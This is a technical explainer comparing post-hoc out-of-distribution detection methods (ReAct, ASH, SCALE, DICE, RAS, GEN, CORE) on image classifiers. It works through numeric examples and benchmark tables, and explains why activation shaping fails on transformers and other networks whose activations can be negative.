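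Logit scaling is closer to a true per-input temperature because it multiplies the finished logits, including b. Djurisic and colleagues multiply by r², which corresponds to a temperature of 1/r². The ID input's score becomes 11.81 and the OOD input's stays at 5.27. Djurisic and colleagues compare logit scaling with Adaptive Temperature Scaling, an earlier method that chooses each input's temperature from signals in intermediate layers. That method needs statistics from the training data, whereas logit scaling computes its multiplier from the input alone.

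Whether the multiplier applies to b can affect the ranking. Suppose b were −6 for both classes. The original probabilities wouldn't change, but both inputs' logits would become −0.75 and −4.5. Logit scaling would multiply the ID input's negative logits by 2.25 and lower its score to −1.69, below the OOD input's −0.73. SCALE would keep the correct order because it doesn't multiply b, so both of its scores would fall by 6. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average energy score of 17.16 on ID images for the ImageNet ResNet-50, so this difference is unlikely to matter for that model.

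The square and the exponential also give r different amounts of influence. On the log scale used to compare linear and exponential scaling, SCALE adds r to the largest logit and logit scaling adds 2 log r. The square therefore responds more strongly than the exponential to a small change in r when r is below 2, and less strongly when r is above 2. The choice made little difference with the CIFAR DenseNets, where logit scaling had an average FPR95 of 12.13% on CIFAR-10 and 37.55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 12.57% and 38.99% for SCALE.

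### Pruning and scaling with other scores

Djurisic and colleagues also combined ASH with several scores on ImageNet, but they didn't use the same version of ASH each time.

| Score | Version of ASH | FPR95 without ASH | FPR95 with ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ASH-B, p = 65 | 64.76 | 37.86 |
| ODIN | ASH-S, p = 90 | 50.80 | 28.59 |
| Energy | ASH-S, p = 90 | 57.47 | 22.80 |

The figures without ASH differ slightly from those in the ReAct experiment because Djurisic and colleagues reran the baselines. A fairer comparison of MSP and the energy score uses ASH-B at p = 65 for both. With the energy score, ASH-B had a false acceptance rate of 22.73% in their main experiment, so it removed about 60% of the false acceptances, compared with 42% with MSP.

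ASH-B helped MSP far more than clipping did. It moves an input's total activation onto its top units, which can widen the gap between logits when those units favour the same class. In the constructed example, the ID input's gap grows from 3.75 to 6 and the OOD input's shrinks to 1.5. Clipping shrinks the OOD gap to 1.25 but doesn't widen the ID gap.

Rounding may be one reason to pair MSP with ASH-B instead of ASH-S. Exponential scaling pushes the top probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic can round it to exactly 1. The usual calculation does this to the constructed ID input, which has a gap of 16.8 after SCALE. Real ImageNet inputs can have multipliers several times larger, so many of them could tie at an MSP of 1. ODIN avoids this by first dividing the logits by a large temperature.

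ASH's gains with MSP were small on the CIFAR networks. ASH-P at p = 95 barely changed FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 48.69% to 48.86%, and ASH-B at p = 70 lowered it from 80.06% to 76.04% on CIFAR-100. With the energy score, ASH-S lowered FPR95 from 26.59% to 15.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.29% to 41.40% on CIFAR-100. Some of the difference between MSP and energy could come from using different versions of ASH.

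Sun and Li applied DICE in the same way with two scores, MSP and the energy score. On their CIFAR-10 network, DICE lowered MSP's average FPR95 from 48.73% to 43.67%, and the energy score's from 26.55% to 20.83%. The reductions are similar in percentage points, but DICE removed 10% of MSP's false acceptances and 22% of the energy score's. Sun and Li point out that their variance argument applies to logits, which suits the energy score better. DICE improved MSP on all six OOD sets but made the energy score worse on Places365. Even so, the energy score with DICE accepted fewer Places365 images (48.59%) than MSP with DICE (59.40%).

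### Maximum logit and GEN

The maximum logit usually ranks inputs in much the same order as the energy score, because the two differ by less than 0.7 whenever MSP is above 50%. SCALE brings them closer by raising MSP towards 1. In the constructed example, the two scores agree to two decimal places after scaling, at 23.53 for the ID input and 14.27 for the OOD input.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that the maximum logit and MSP often perform similarly on CIFAR-10, while the maximum logit can be much better on ImageNet. In the paper's own benchmark, which scores did best depended on the network and on how far the OOD images were from the training data. Convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers had different leading scores. A ranking of scores measured on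 one ResNet-50 may therefore not carry over to other networks.

GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, like MSP, but it is much more sensitive to small ones. For the most probable classes, it computes

−Σ p_c^γ (1 − p_c)^γ

A small exponent γ in the GEN score magnifies the effect of tiny probabilities. With γ = 0.1, the constructed inputs have GEN scores of −0.37 (ID) and −0.72 (OOD) after SCALE, although their MSP values are almost identical. A score like GEN depends more on the differences between logits than on their size.

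Guglielmo and Masana paired their own edit, RAS, with GEN and the energy score. RAS gives every input the average ID activation profile while keeping the order of its units. The table gives FPR95, in percent, before and after RAS.

| Training data | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.24 → 40.16 | 41.04 → 37.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.26 → 52.31 | 55.95 → 51.88 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.01 → 36.70 | 41.34 → 37.91 |
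| ImageNet | 50.46 → 40.92 | 47.49 → 42.80 |

GEN gained less than the energy score on three of the four datasets, partly because it started from a lower error rate. After RAS, GEN was better than the energy score on the two CIFAR datasets and worse on the two ImageNet ones. A score that ignores the overall level of the logits, as GEN does, can therefore still benefit from an edit. MSP's smaller gains are probably related to the low weight it gives small probabilities.

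### Scores based on distance

A distance-based detector compares an input's activations with those of the training data. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to one of the closest training examples. It doesn't use the final layer, so removing that layer's weights with DICE doesn't affect it. SCALE has no effect either if the detector first rescales every activation vector to the same length, as some detectors do. Any edit to a new input's activations must also be made to the stored examples, or the detector will compare edited activations with unedited ones.

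Clipping can make distance-based detection harder. If the constructed ID input is the stored training example, the OOD input is 4.90 away from it. Clipping both vectors at 2 reduces this distance to 3.20, because it lowers the large activation that set them apart. Pruning both at p = 50 instead increases the distance to 5.52. The effects on the energy score are the opposite, since clipping separated the inputs and pruning alone put them in the wrong order.

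Sun and colleagues describe ReAct as less compatible with the Mahalanobis score. This score measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much in-distribution activations normally vary in each direction.

Djurisic and colleagues combined ASH with a nearest-neighbour detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The detector uses the penultimate activations, so they applied ASH one layer earlier, right after the network's fourth block. All figures are percentages averaged over five OOD sets.

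| Edit | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.49 | 94.73 |
| ASH-S, p = 65 | 28.10 | 94.78 |
| ASH-S, p = 80 | 26.90 | 94.89 |
| ASH-S, p = 90 | 28.18 | 94.65 |
| ASH-B, p = 40 | 21.53 | 95.90 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 35.12 | 93.32 |
| ASH-B, p = 90 | 37.54 | 93.58 |

ASH-S lowered FPR95 by at most 1.59 points, far less than it did with the energy score. ASH-B helped considerably on average at p = 40 but made detection worse at the other two percentiles. Even at p = 40, FPR95 fell from 27.97% to 11.21% on house numbers but rose from 24.68% to 27.29% on iSUN. With only three percentiles tested, we can't tell how narrow the useful range is.

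RAS worked better with the Mahalanobis score. It lowered average FPR95 from 69.5% to 41.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and from 79.5% to 50.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 49.5% to 48.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. RAS gives every vector the same length, so Guglielmo and Masana compared it with a variant that only equalises lengths. That variant reached 46.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 72.9% on CIFAR-100, so equal length explains much of RAS's benefit on CIFAR-10 but little of it on CIFAR-100.

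Some scores combine logits with distance. ViM takes the energy score and subtracts a multiple of how far an input's activations lie outside the main directions of the ID data. On ImageNet, RAS made ViM worse, raising its FPR95 from 43.04% to 45.13% and lowering its AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47%. This contradicts Guglielmo and Masana's statement that RAS helps regardless of the score. RAS probably hurts ViM because it makes an unfamiliar activation pattern look more like an ID one, which could remove some of the distance that ViM measures.

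### Combining DICE with clipping

The activation and weight edits are all meant to reduce the logits that OOD inputs get from atypical activation patterns, relative to the logits of ID inputs. Clipping penalises large activations, DICE penalises activity on links that contribute little for ID images, and scaling penalises activity concentrated in a few units. Adding a second edit helps when it lowers OOD scores that the first leaves high.

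DICE changes W and clipping changes h, so the two can be combined directly. The energy scores below use the same settings as before.

| Input | DICE | Clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID input, (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | 4.79 | 5.27 | 4.79 |
| OOD input, (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) | 1.89 | 3.00 | 1.89 |
| OOD input, (4.5, 0, 1.5, 0) | 5.27 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0) | 5.26 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

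Clipping adds nothing for the first OOD input because DICE has already removed the link from unit 4, but it reduces the second input's score, which DICE failed to do. The combination also repeats clipping's mistake on the unusually clear picture, which still scores below the second OOD input.

Sun and Li tested the combination on the ImageNet ResNet-50, and Djurisic and colleagues tested it on MobileNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

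| OOD set | ResNet-50, ReAct | ResNet-50, DICE | ResNet-50, both | MobileNet, ReAct | MobileNet, DICE | MobileNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38 | 25.63 | 18.64 | 42.40 | 43.09 | 32.30 |
| SUN | 24.20 | 35.15 | 25.45 | 47.69 | 38.69 | 31.22 |
| Places | 33.85 | 46.49 | 36.86 | 51.56 | 53.11 | 46.78 |
| Textures | 47.30 | 31.72 | 28.07 | 38.42 | 32.80 | 16.28 |
| Average | 31.43 | 34.75 | 27.25 | 45.02 | 41.92 | 31.64 |

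On the ResNet-50, combining DICE with ReAct beat DICE alone on all four sets, but its overall advantage over ReAct alone came from Textures, where clipping had worked poorly. Over the other three sets, the false positive rate averaged 26.14% for ReAct alone and 26.98% for the combination.

The MobileNet results are more encouraging, since the combination beat both methods on every set and its average was better than ASH-B's 35.66% on that network. However, Djurisic and colleagues reported the best of nine pairs of settings for the combination, while they ran DICE alone at its recommended setting. The best pair removed only 10% of the weights, compared with 70% for DICE alone.

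### Combining clipping with ASH

Djurisic and colleagues present ASH as an improvement that works with existing methods, including ReAct. On ImageNet, adding ASH-S to ReAct lowered FPR95 from 31.43% to 24.88%, but ASH-S alone reached 22.80%. Adding clipping to ASH-S therefore raised FPR95, and it also lowered AUROC from 95.12% to 94.27%. On CIFAR-100, clipping raised the FPR95 of ASH-S only slightly, from 41.40% to 41.64%. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 15.05% to 16.35% while AUROC improved from 96.61% to 96.91%, although the two versions used different pruning percentiles.

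In the constructed example, clipping at 2 before applying ASH-S improves the separation, since it leaves the ID input's score at 17.93 and lowers the OOD input's from 14.27 to 7.51. In the ImageNet test, however, the ceiling of 1.0 was the 90th percentile of ID activations, and ASH-S kept the top tenth of each input's activations. For a typical ID image, the clipped activations are therefore largely the ones that ASH-S keeps. If clipping comes first, most of the activations that survive pruning equal the ceiling, and the result resembles ASH-B with exp(r) in place of r. This would discard the differences in size that ASH-S normally keeps. Consistent with this, the combination's FPR95 lies between those of ASH-S (22.80%) and ASH-B (27.58%) at p = 90.

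Clipping can also make r less informative. An OOD input with activations (0.5, 1, 1.5, 4.5) has an r of 1.25 at p = 50, compared with 1.5 for the ID input. After clipping at 2, its r rises to 1.43, because clipping removes a larger share of the top activations than of the total. ASH-S then gives it almost the same multiplier as the ID input. Clipping has lowered this input's logits, but it has also removed most of the concentration that would have given it a smaller multiplier.

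## Why do the methods fail on some architectures?

ReAct, ASH and SCALE were developed on networks whose penultimate activations come from a ReLU. They also help on other networks of this kind, but by varying amounts. Djurisic and colleagues also ran their ImageNet test on MobileNetV2, which passes 1,280 non-negative activations to its final layer. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four OOD sets and the share of the energy score's false acceptances that each method removed on the two networks.

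| Method | FPR95, MobileNetV2 | Share removed, MobileNetV2 | Share removed, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.39 | – | – |
| ReAct | 45.02 | 28% | 46% |
| DICE | 41.92 | 33% | 41% |
| ASH-P | 57.15 | 8% | 14% |
| ASH-B | 35.66 | 43% | 61% |
| ASH-S | 38.67 | 38% | 61% |

Every method helped on MobileNetV2, but less than on the ResNet-50. The best version of ASH also depends on the network. ASH-B and ASH-S performed about equally well on the ResNet-50, but ASH-B did better on MobileNetV2 for every dataset except Textures. ASH-S did better on the CIFAR DenseNets.

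Ending in a ReLU doesn't guarantee that clipping will help, either. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested clipping on a CIFAR-100 WideResNet, which also ends in a ReLU. Clipping lowered its average AUROC over eight OOD sets from 77.2% to 75.9%. Most of the drop came from handwritten digits, where AUROC fell from 76.8% to 55.7%, while several other sets improved.

### The factor r without a ReLU

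Some of the methods do far worse than the plain energy score on networks whose activations can be negative. One reason is that the ratio r, which is at least 1 for rectified activations, can be close to zero or negative on these networks.

For activations (3, 1, −2, −3) and p = 50, the total is −1 and the upper half sums to 4, so the ratio r is −0.25. SCALE then multiplies the activations by exp(−0.25) = 0.78, which shrinks them when it is supposed to enlarge them. ASH-B fails more directly because it spreads the original total over the remaining units, giving each −0.5. This makes the two highest activations negative, so they now count against the classes they had supported.

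Enough small negative values can also distort r. Suppose 200 of 1,000 units have an activation of 0.5 and the other 800 have −0.1. With p = 80, r is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2. If the 800 low values are −0.12 instead, r is 0.04, and if they are −0.08, r is 0.36. The multiplier ranges from 1.04 to 1.43, although the 200 active units haven't changed. EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, could have this problem because it replaces ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function whose output can fall to about −0.28.

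Vision transformers have larger negative activations. A transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches, keeps a vector for each patch and one extra vector, the class token, and classifies the image from the final class token. Just before the last linear layer, it applies a step called LayerNorm. For each input separately, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies unit j by a learned scale g_j and adds a learned shift s_j:

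h_j = g_j n_j + s_j

The normalized values n_j always sum to zero. If all the scales g_j were equal, the numerator of r would therefore be the same for every input, because the activations would always add up to the sum of the shifts. An input with a few very large activations would get a smaller multiplier than others if that sum were positive, and a larger one if it were negative. There is no obvious reason why training would produce one sign rather than the other.

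Real scales differ between units, so the total does vary from input to input. But in the plots in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, r still doesn't separate ImageNet images from OOD images with the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and is sometimes larger for the OOD images. With a ResNet-50, r clearly separates the two groups.

LayerNorm doesn't remove the pattern r was meant to measure. The vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) have the same mean and standard deviation, and both have an r of 0, but the second concentrates its activity in two units. A ceiling of 1 would leave the first vector unchanged and lower the largest value in the second. Computing r from absolute values also separates them, giving 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Setting negative values to zero first, as logit scaling does, gives 1 for both, because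 the upper half then contains all the remaining activity.

### Results on EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ViT

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the methods on four ImageNet networks whose penultimate activations can be negative. Two are versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design choices taken from transformers, including LayerNorm. All figures are average AUROC in percent over the same five OOD sets, with each method at its best setting.

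| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T (small) | ConvNeXt-B (larger) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 43.32 | 57.78 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 31.01 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
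| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

SCALE is the best method on the ResNet-50 but worse than the plain energy score on three of the other four networks. ReAct and RAS improve on the energy score on all five. ReAct's ceiling works the same way whether or not other activations are negative. RAS gives every input the average ID activation profile, so it needs only how the input's units rank by activation. ReAct's gain is largest on ConvNeXt-B, at 21.49 points, and smallest on the ResNet-50.

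On ConvNeXt-B, SCALE and ASH-B both beat the energy score by about six points, so Guglielmo and Masana's conclusion that ASH and SCALE fail on ConvNeXt and ViT is too strong for that network. Both methods still trail RAS there by almost 20 points. A multiplier can also work well on these networks if it uses another signal. AdaSCALE, which sets each input's percentile by testing how stable its activations are, reached 85.79% on ConvNeXt-B and 82.43% on ViT-B/16, slightly better than RAS, although RAS had the lower FPR95 on both.

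DICE's results are harder to explain. It ranks links by their average contribution to the logits, so a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight correctly counts as positive. Averaging over all classes already undervalues specialised units, and it may do more harm after LayerNorm. A unit there could easily be strongly positive for some classes and strongly negative for others, so its mean activation would be close to zero. But DICE improved detection on ViT-B/16, which has a final LayerNorm, and did worst on EfficientNet-B0, which doesn't.

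### Pruning signed activations

The breakdown of r can't explain the worst results in the table. ASH-P only deletes activations and never computes r, yet its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is 22.32%, almost the same as ASH-S's 22.68%. If r is close to zero for most inputs, ASH-S multiplies activations by about 1, which makes it nearly identical to ASH-P. The breakdown of r would then remove the benefit of scaling, but pruning would cause most of the drop in AUROC.

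After a ReLU, an input's lowest activations are also the smallest in magnitude, but without one they may be large negative values. For example, pruning the lower half of (3, 1, −2, −3) deletes the −3, which has the same magnitude as the 3 it keeps. A large negative activation can be evidence for a class, because multiplying it by a negative weight raises that class's logit.

Suppose, as a variant of the constructed example, that class A has weights (1, 1, −1, −1). The ID input has activations (3, 1, −2, −3), and the OOD input has (4, 1, −1, 0). With p = 50, or a ceiling of 2 for clipping, the logits for A are:

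| Edit | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| Clipping (ReAct) | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Pruning (ASH-P) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Scaling (SCALE) | 7.01 | 13.35 |
| Pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 3.12 | 11.13 |

The ID input gets 5 of its 9 points from negative activations, and pruning removes all 5. The OOD input loses only 1 point, so it ends up with the higher logit. Scaling also gives the OOD input the higher logit, because the ID input's negative activations reduce its total, which makes its multiplier 0.78, compared with 2.23 for the OOD input. Clipping removes 1 point from the ID input and 2 from the OOD input, so the ID input still has the higher logit.

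ASH failed in these tests even at the best percentile found. At a very low percentile, ASH-P removes almost no activations and should perform about as well as the plain energy score, so the search presumably covered only higher percentiles. If so, the results show that heavy pruning fails on these networks but provide little evidence about removing only a few activations.

### When the ranking is reversed

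A score with an AUROC far below 50% still helps separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of ASH-P's score would raise its AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 22.32% to 77.68%, which is better than the energy score's 72.35%. On ConvNeXt-B, the same change would raise it from 16.89% to 83.11%, which is better than ReAct.

The reversal may come from the extreme positive and negative activations that OOD images produce in several of these networks. Pruning keeps the extreme positive values, which could give OOD images high logits, and deletes the negative values that may have supported the correct class for ID images. The deleted negative values are probably an important part of the explanation, because the ResNet-50 also has stronger top activations on OOD images, but pruning slightly improves its results.

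Reversing the score isn't a practical remedy, because an engineer would need OOD data to know when to do it. The correct direction can also change between OOD sets on the same network. Yang and colleagues tested ASH on a ViT-B/16 and on Swin-B, with these AUROC figures in percent:

| OOD set | ViT-B/16, energy | ViT-B/16, ASH | Swin-B, energy | Swin-B, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.4 | 24.5 | 95.2 | 77.6 |
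| SUN | 81.3 | 41.2 | 81.3 | 52.1 |
| Places | 77.1 | 39.7 | 77.0 | 43.4 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 28.3 |
| Average of eight sets | 79.3 | 36.8 | 84.0 | 53.4 |

The ViT average of 36.8% is well below chance, which means the ranking is reversed, although Yang and colleagues describe the result as near chance. The Swin average of 53.4% is close to chance, but results differ widely between datasets. ASH ranks most iNaturalist images correctly and most texture photographs in reverse, so reversing the score would help with the textures but fail on iNaturalist.

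They also say that activation-shaping methods collapse on both transformers, but only ASH does. On ViT-B/16, ReAct had the lowest FPR95 of the 17 methods they compared, 57.7%, compared with 60.7% for the energy score. On Swin-B, SCALE raised AUROC by one point and left FPR95 at 44.8%, which is roughly what we would expect if LayerNorm kept r near zero and the multiplier near 1.

### Two versions of the same transformer

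ASH's AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 36.8% in *CORE* and between 22% and 53% in the comparison by Guglielmo and Masana, depending on the version of ASH. To reconcile the two papers, we first need to know which version *CORE* used. *CORE* describes ASH as zeroing activations below a percentile and doesn't mention rescaling. With a ResNet-50 and the four original ImageNet OOD sets, its version of ASH removed 11% of the energy score's false acceptances. In the original experiment, ASH-P removed 14% and ASH-S removed 61%, so *CORE* probably tested ASH-P, which only prunes.

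The papers also used different OOD sets, but five sets appear in both. Averaging the published AUROC figures over those five gives:

| Source of the ViT-B/16 results | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | ASH, pruning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmo and Masana | 72.4 | 79.1 | 68.6 | 22.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 79.5 | 82.4 | 71.5 | 37.0 |

The choice of OOD sets therefore doesn't explain the gap. The energy score differs by seven points even though it has no settings to tune. For the ResNet-50, the same comparison gives 84.0% and 82.9%, so small differences in the images or their preparation probably matter little. The most likely cause is that the two groups used separately trained copies of ViT-B/16, one from the torchvision library and the other from timm. For ASH, different percentiles may have widened the gap.

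On both copies, ReAct helps, SCALE hurts and pruning reverses the ranking. But the performance of each method, including the unedited energy score, depends on the network's training as well as its architecture.

### Activation function, LayerNorm or training?

Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, eight of which have penultimate activations that can be negative. They also list each model's activation function, which is GELU for the transformers and ConvNeXts and SiLU for the EfficientNets. Listing the activation function is slightly misleading for the transformers, because a LayerNorm comes after the GELU and centres the activations. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17, and even if a ReLU replaced every GELU, the LayerNorm would still make some penultimate activations negative.

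EfficientNet-B0 gives the best evidence about the activation function by itself. It has no final LayerNorm and only small negative values, but SCALE still lowered its AUROC by 17.71 points, so scaling can fail without a final LayerNorm. A final LayerNorm does seem to make pruning worse, since ASH-P lowered AUROC by 13.52 points on EfficientNet-B0 and by between 37 and 51 points on the two ConvNeXts and ViT-B/16. However, these networks differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice, with and without a ReLU after its last normalization step.

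Training affects the results even when the final layers are similar. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* examines ViT-B/16 together with DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B, two transformers of similar design that were trained differently. Computing r from absolute values separated ID from OOD images with ViT-B/16, but made the separation look worse with DeiT3-B. With BEiTv2-B, the two groups nearly coincided. LayerNorm alone therefore doesn't determine how concentrated the activations of OOD images are.

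Part of the problem exists before the activations are modified. ConvNeXt-B classifies 83.74% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.17% for the ResNet-50, but the energy score has an AUROC of only 59.36% on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 84.03% on the ResNet-50. A more accurate classifier can thus have logits that are much less useful for OOD detection. ReAct's gain of 21 points on ConvNeXt-B is also less impressive than it looks, because the original score was only slightly better than guessing.

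Detectors that don't shape activations can also depend heavily on the network. Yang and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour detector with 1% of the training images to compare against reached an AUROC of 73.0% on the ResNet-50 but only 44.8% on ViT-B/16. With all the training images, its AUROC on ViT-B/16 rose to 77.8%, so the small sample caused much of that failure.

The paper's own method, CORE, uses information that the predicted class's logit leaves out. It splits the activation vector into a part parallel to that class's weights and a remainder perpendicular to them. It then measures how closely the remainder's direction matches the average for that class's training images, puts this similarity and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them. CORE reached 84.3% on ViT-B/16 and 90.7% on Swin-B, ahead of ReAct's 81.8% and 86.7%. On the ResNet-50, it tied with SCALE at 86.7%.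 The gap in similarity between ID and OOD images was larger in the transformers (0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B) than in the convolutional networks (0.09 on the ResNet-50).

All of these networks are image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, but the same reasoning gives some predictions for other models. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions, and it scales the image and text vectors to length 1 before the comparison. Multiplying an image vector by exp(r) before that scaling would have no effect, but clipping or pruning could still change the vector's direction. Language models usually normalize their last hidden layer and have activations of both signs, so pruning the lowest values would again delete strong negative ones.

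## How are the percentile and the layer chosen, and what does it cost?

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct removes nearly half of the energy score's false acceptances when it clips activations at the 90th percentile, but adds to them when it clips at the 65th. Engineers using these methods therefore have to choose the percentile carefully, without seeing the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive after deployment.

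Sun et al. and Djurisic et al. measured how p affects this network, using the same four OOD sets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. Without editing the activations, the average is 58.41%.

| p | ReAct | ASH-S | ASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 44.57 | 40.49 | 45.43 |
| 95 | 35.39 | 25.97 | 32.64 |
| 90 | 31.43 | 22.80 | 27.58 |
| 85 | 34.08 | 24.28 | 25.26 |
| 80 | 41.51 | 26.59 | 24.04 |
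| 70 | – | 31.64 | 22.39 |
| 65 | 74.62 | – | 22.73 |

ReAct is the most sensitive to a percentile that is too low. Lowering p from 90 to 80 raises FPR95 by ten points for ReAct and four for ASH-S, but improves it for ASH-B.

### Why each curve bends

At p = 99, ReAct's ceiling is 2.25, and it clips only about 20 of the 2,048 activations in an average ID image. An OOD image can still have many activations just below this ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 1.00, at p = 90, reduces these too. At p = 65, the ceiling is 0.50, and about 717 activations in an average ID image exceed it. Clipping sets them all to 0.50, so ID images lose the large activations that gave them high logits. At p = 10, nearly all activations are equal, and the network classifies only 1.22% of ImageNet images correctly.

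The constructed example has the same kind of optimum:

| Ceiling c | None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, ID input | 5.27 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 3.13 | 0.69 |
| Energy score, OOD input | 5.27 | 3.85 | 3.00 | 1.97 | 0.69 |

Only the OOD input loses anything as c falls to 2. Below 2, the ID input loses more because it has more active units that contribute to its top logit.

ASH-S gets worse at low percentiles because r varies less between inputs. The maximum value of r is about 3.3 at p = 70 and 10 at p = 90. In the rectified bell curve model behind SCALE, with γ = 1 for ID inputs and γ = 0.5 for OOD inputs, the ID multiplier is 2.3 times the OOD multiplier at p = 90 but only 1.3 times at p = 70.

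In the same model, the multipliers keep moving apart as p rises to 99, so ASH-S probably gets worse there because r becomes unreliable, which is the reason Xu and colleagues gave for SCALE. At p = 99, only about 20 units determine the denominator of r, and r is near 30 for an ID input in the model. A 3% error in r changes exp(r) by a factor of almost 2.5. At p = 90, r is about 3.9, and the same relative error changes the multiplier by about 12%. The remaining units also contain less information about the class at p = 99, since accuracy falls to 64.98%.

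ASH-B does best at p = 70. It has no exponential multiplier that would benefit from a high percentile, and averaging class weights over the roughly 614 units that remain is less noisy than averaging over 20. But p can't be too low, because at p = 0 ASH-B gives every unit the same value, which erases the pattern that identifies an image's class.

DICE has a much wider safe range. On ImageNet, its FPR95 hardly changes between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. On Sun and Li's CIFAR-10 network, it is 21.76% at p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, even though raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 deletes another 1,368 of the final layer's 3,420 weights. The weights in the middle of DICE's ranking must contribute almost nothing to the output for either in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs. At p = 0.99, DICE starts deleting important weights, and FPR95 jumps to 57.57%.

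### A good setting on one network can fail on another

Djurisic and colleagues also tried ASH on two other ImageNet networks with rectified activations, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The settings that worked on the ResNet-50 didn't reliably work on them.

| Network | Energy | ASH-S, p = 90 | ASH-B, p = 65 | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 50.40 | 30.30 | 47.08 | 30.38 (ASH-B, p = 90) |
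| VGG-16 | 54.33 | 52.09 | 32.20 | 41.49 (ASH-S, p = 99) |

On DenseNet-121, ASH-B's ResNet-50 setting gives only about a sixth of the improvement that p = 90 gives. On VGG-16, ASH-S barely helps at p = 90 and does best at p = 99, its worst setting in the ResNet-50 sweep. The training data can matter too. For their main ASH-B results, Djurisic and colleagues used p = 65 on ImageNet, 85 on CIFAR-100 and 95 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR experiments also used a different architecture.

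### Choosing p without the deployment data

ReAct and DICE use artificial images to choose p:

1. Generate images of random noise by drawing every pixel value independently from a standard bell curve.
2. For each candidate p, score these images and a set of ID images.
3. Keep the p with the lowest FPR95.

Sun and colleagues compared seven values of p for ReAct and chose p = 90 using noise images. That value was also the best of the seven on the four real OOD sets. For DICE on ImageNet, choosing among six values with noise images gave p = 0.7. Its FPR95 on the real sets was 34.75%, only slightly higher than the 34.58% for the best value, p = 0.5.

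Noise worked for ReAct partly because it produces the same skewed activations in the ResNet-50 as real OOD images do. Sun and colleagues checked this before relying on it. On a network where real OOD images have weaker top activations than ID images, as in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 described earlier, tuning on noise could select the wrong percentile. Noise images can also be so easy to detect that every candidate percentile rejects them all, which leaves no basis for choosing between the candidates.

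Other researchers tune on real outliers. The OpenOOD benchmark provides separate OOD images for this purpose, which for ImageNet include the OpenImage-O photographs that Mondal and colleagues used to tune their curve. One of the test sets comes from the same source, so the validation data resembles part of the test data more closely than an engineer could normally arrange.

Tuning on outliers weakens the claim that a method needs no OOD data. Djurisic and colleagues say that ASH assumes no knowledge of the training or test distributions. That is true of the shaping step, which uses only the current input, but someone still has to choose p. They describe their reported settings as the best-performing ones on each dataset and don't mention a separate validation set for choosing them. Reporting the best setting probably exaggerates the results of ASH-S only slightly on the ResNet-50, because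 its FPR95 stays within 0.1 points from p = 90 to p = 92. On VGG-16, an engineer without outlier data might not find the setting that produced the published results.

RAS avoids the problem because it has no percentile. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares it with the best configurations of ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE, each tuned on OOD data. This favours the competitors, yet RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of eight combinations of network and training data, and the highest AUROC in five. The paper's claim that RAS beats every competitor in all but one case is therefore true only of FPR95.

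The exception by both measures is the ImageNet ResNet-50, where RAS had an FPR95 of 40.92% and a tuned SCALE reached 34.02%. For an engineer who already knows the right percentile, RAS is therefore about seven points worse. A poorly chosen percentile can raise FPR95 by more than that. In the earlier sweep, moving ASH-S from p = 90 to p = 70 added almost nine points, although on different OOD sets.

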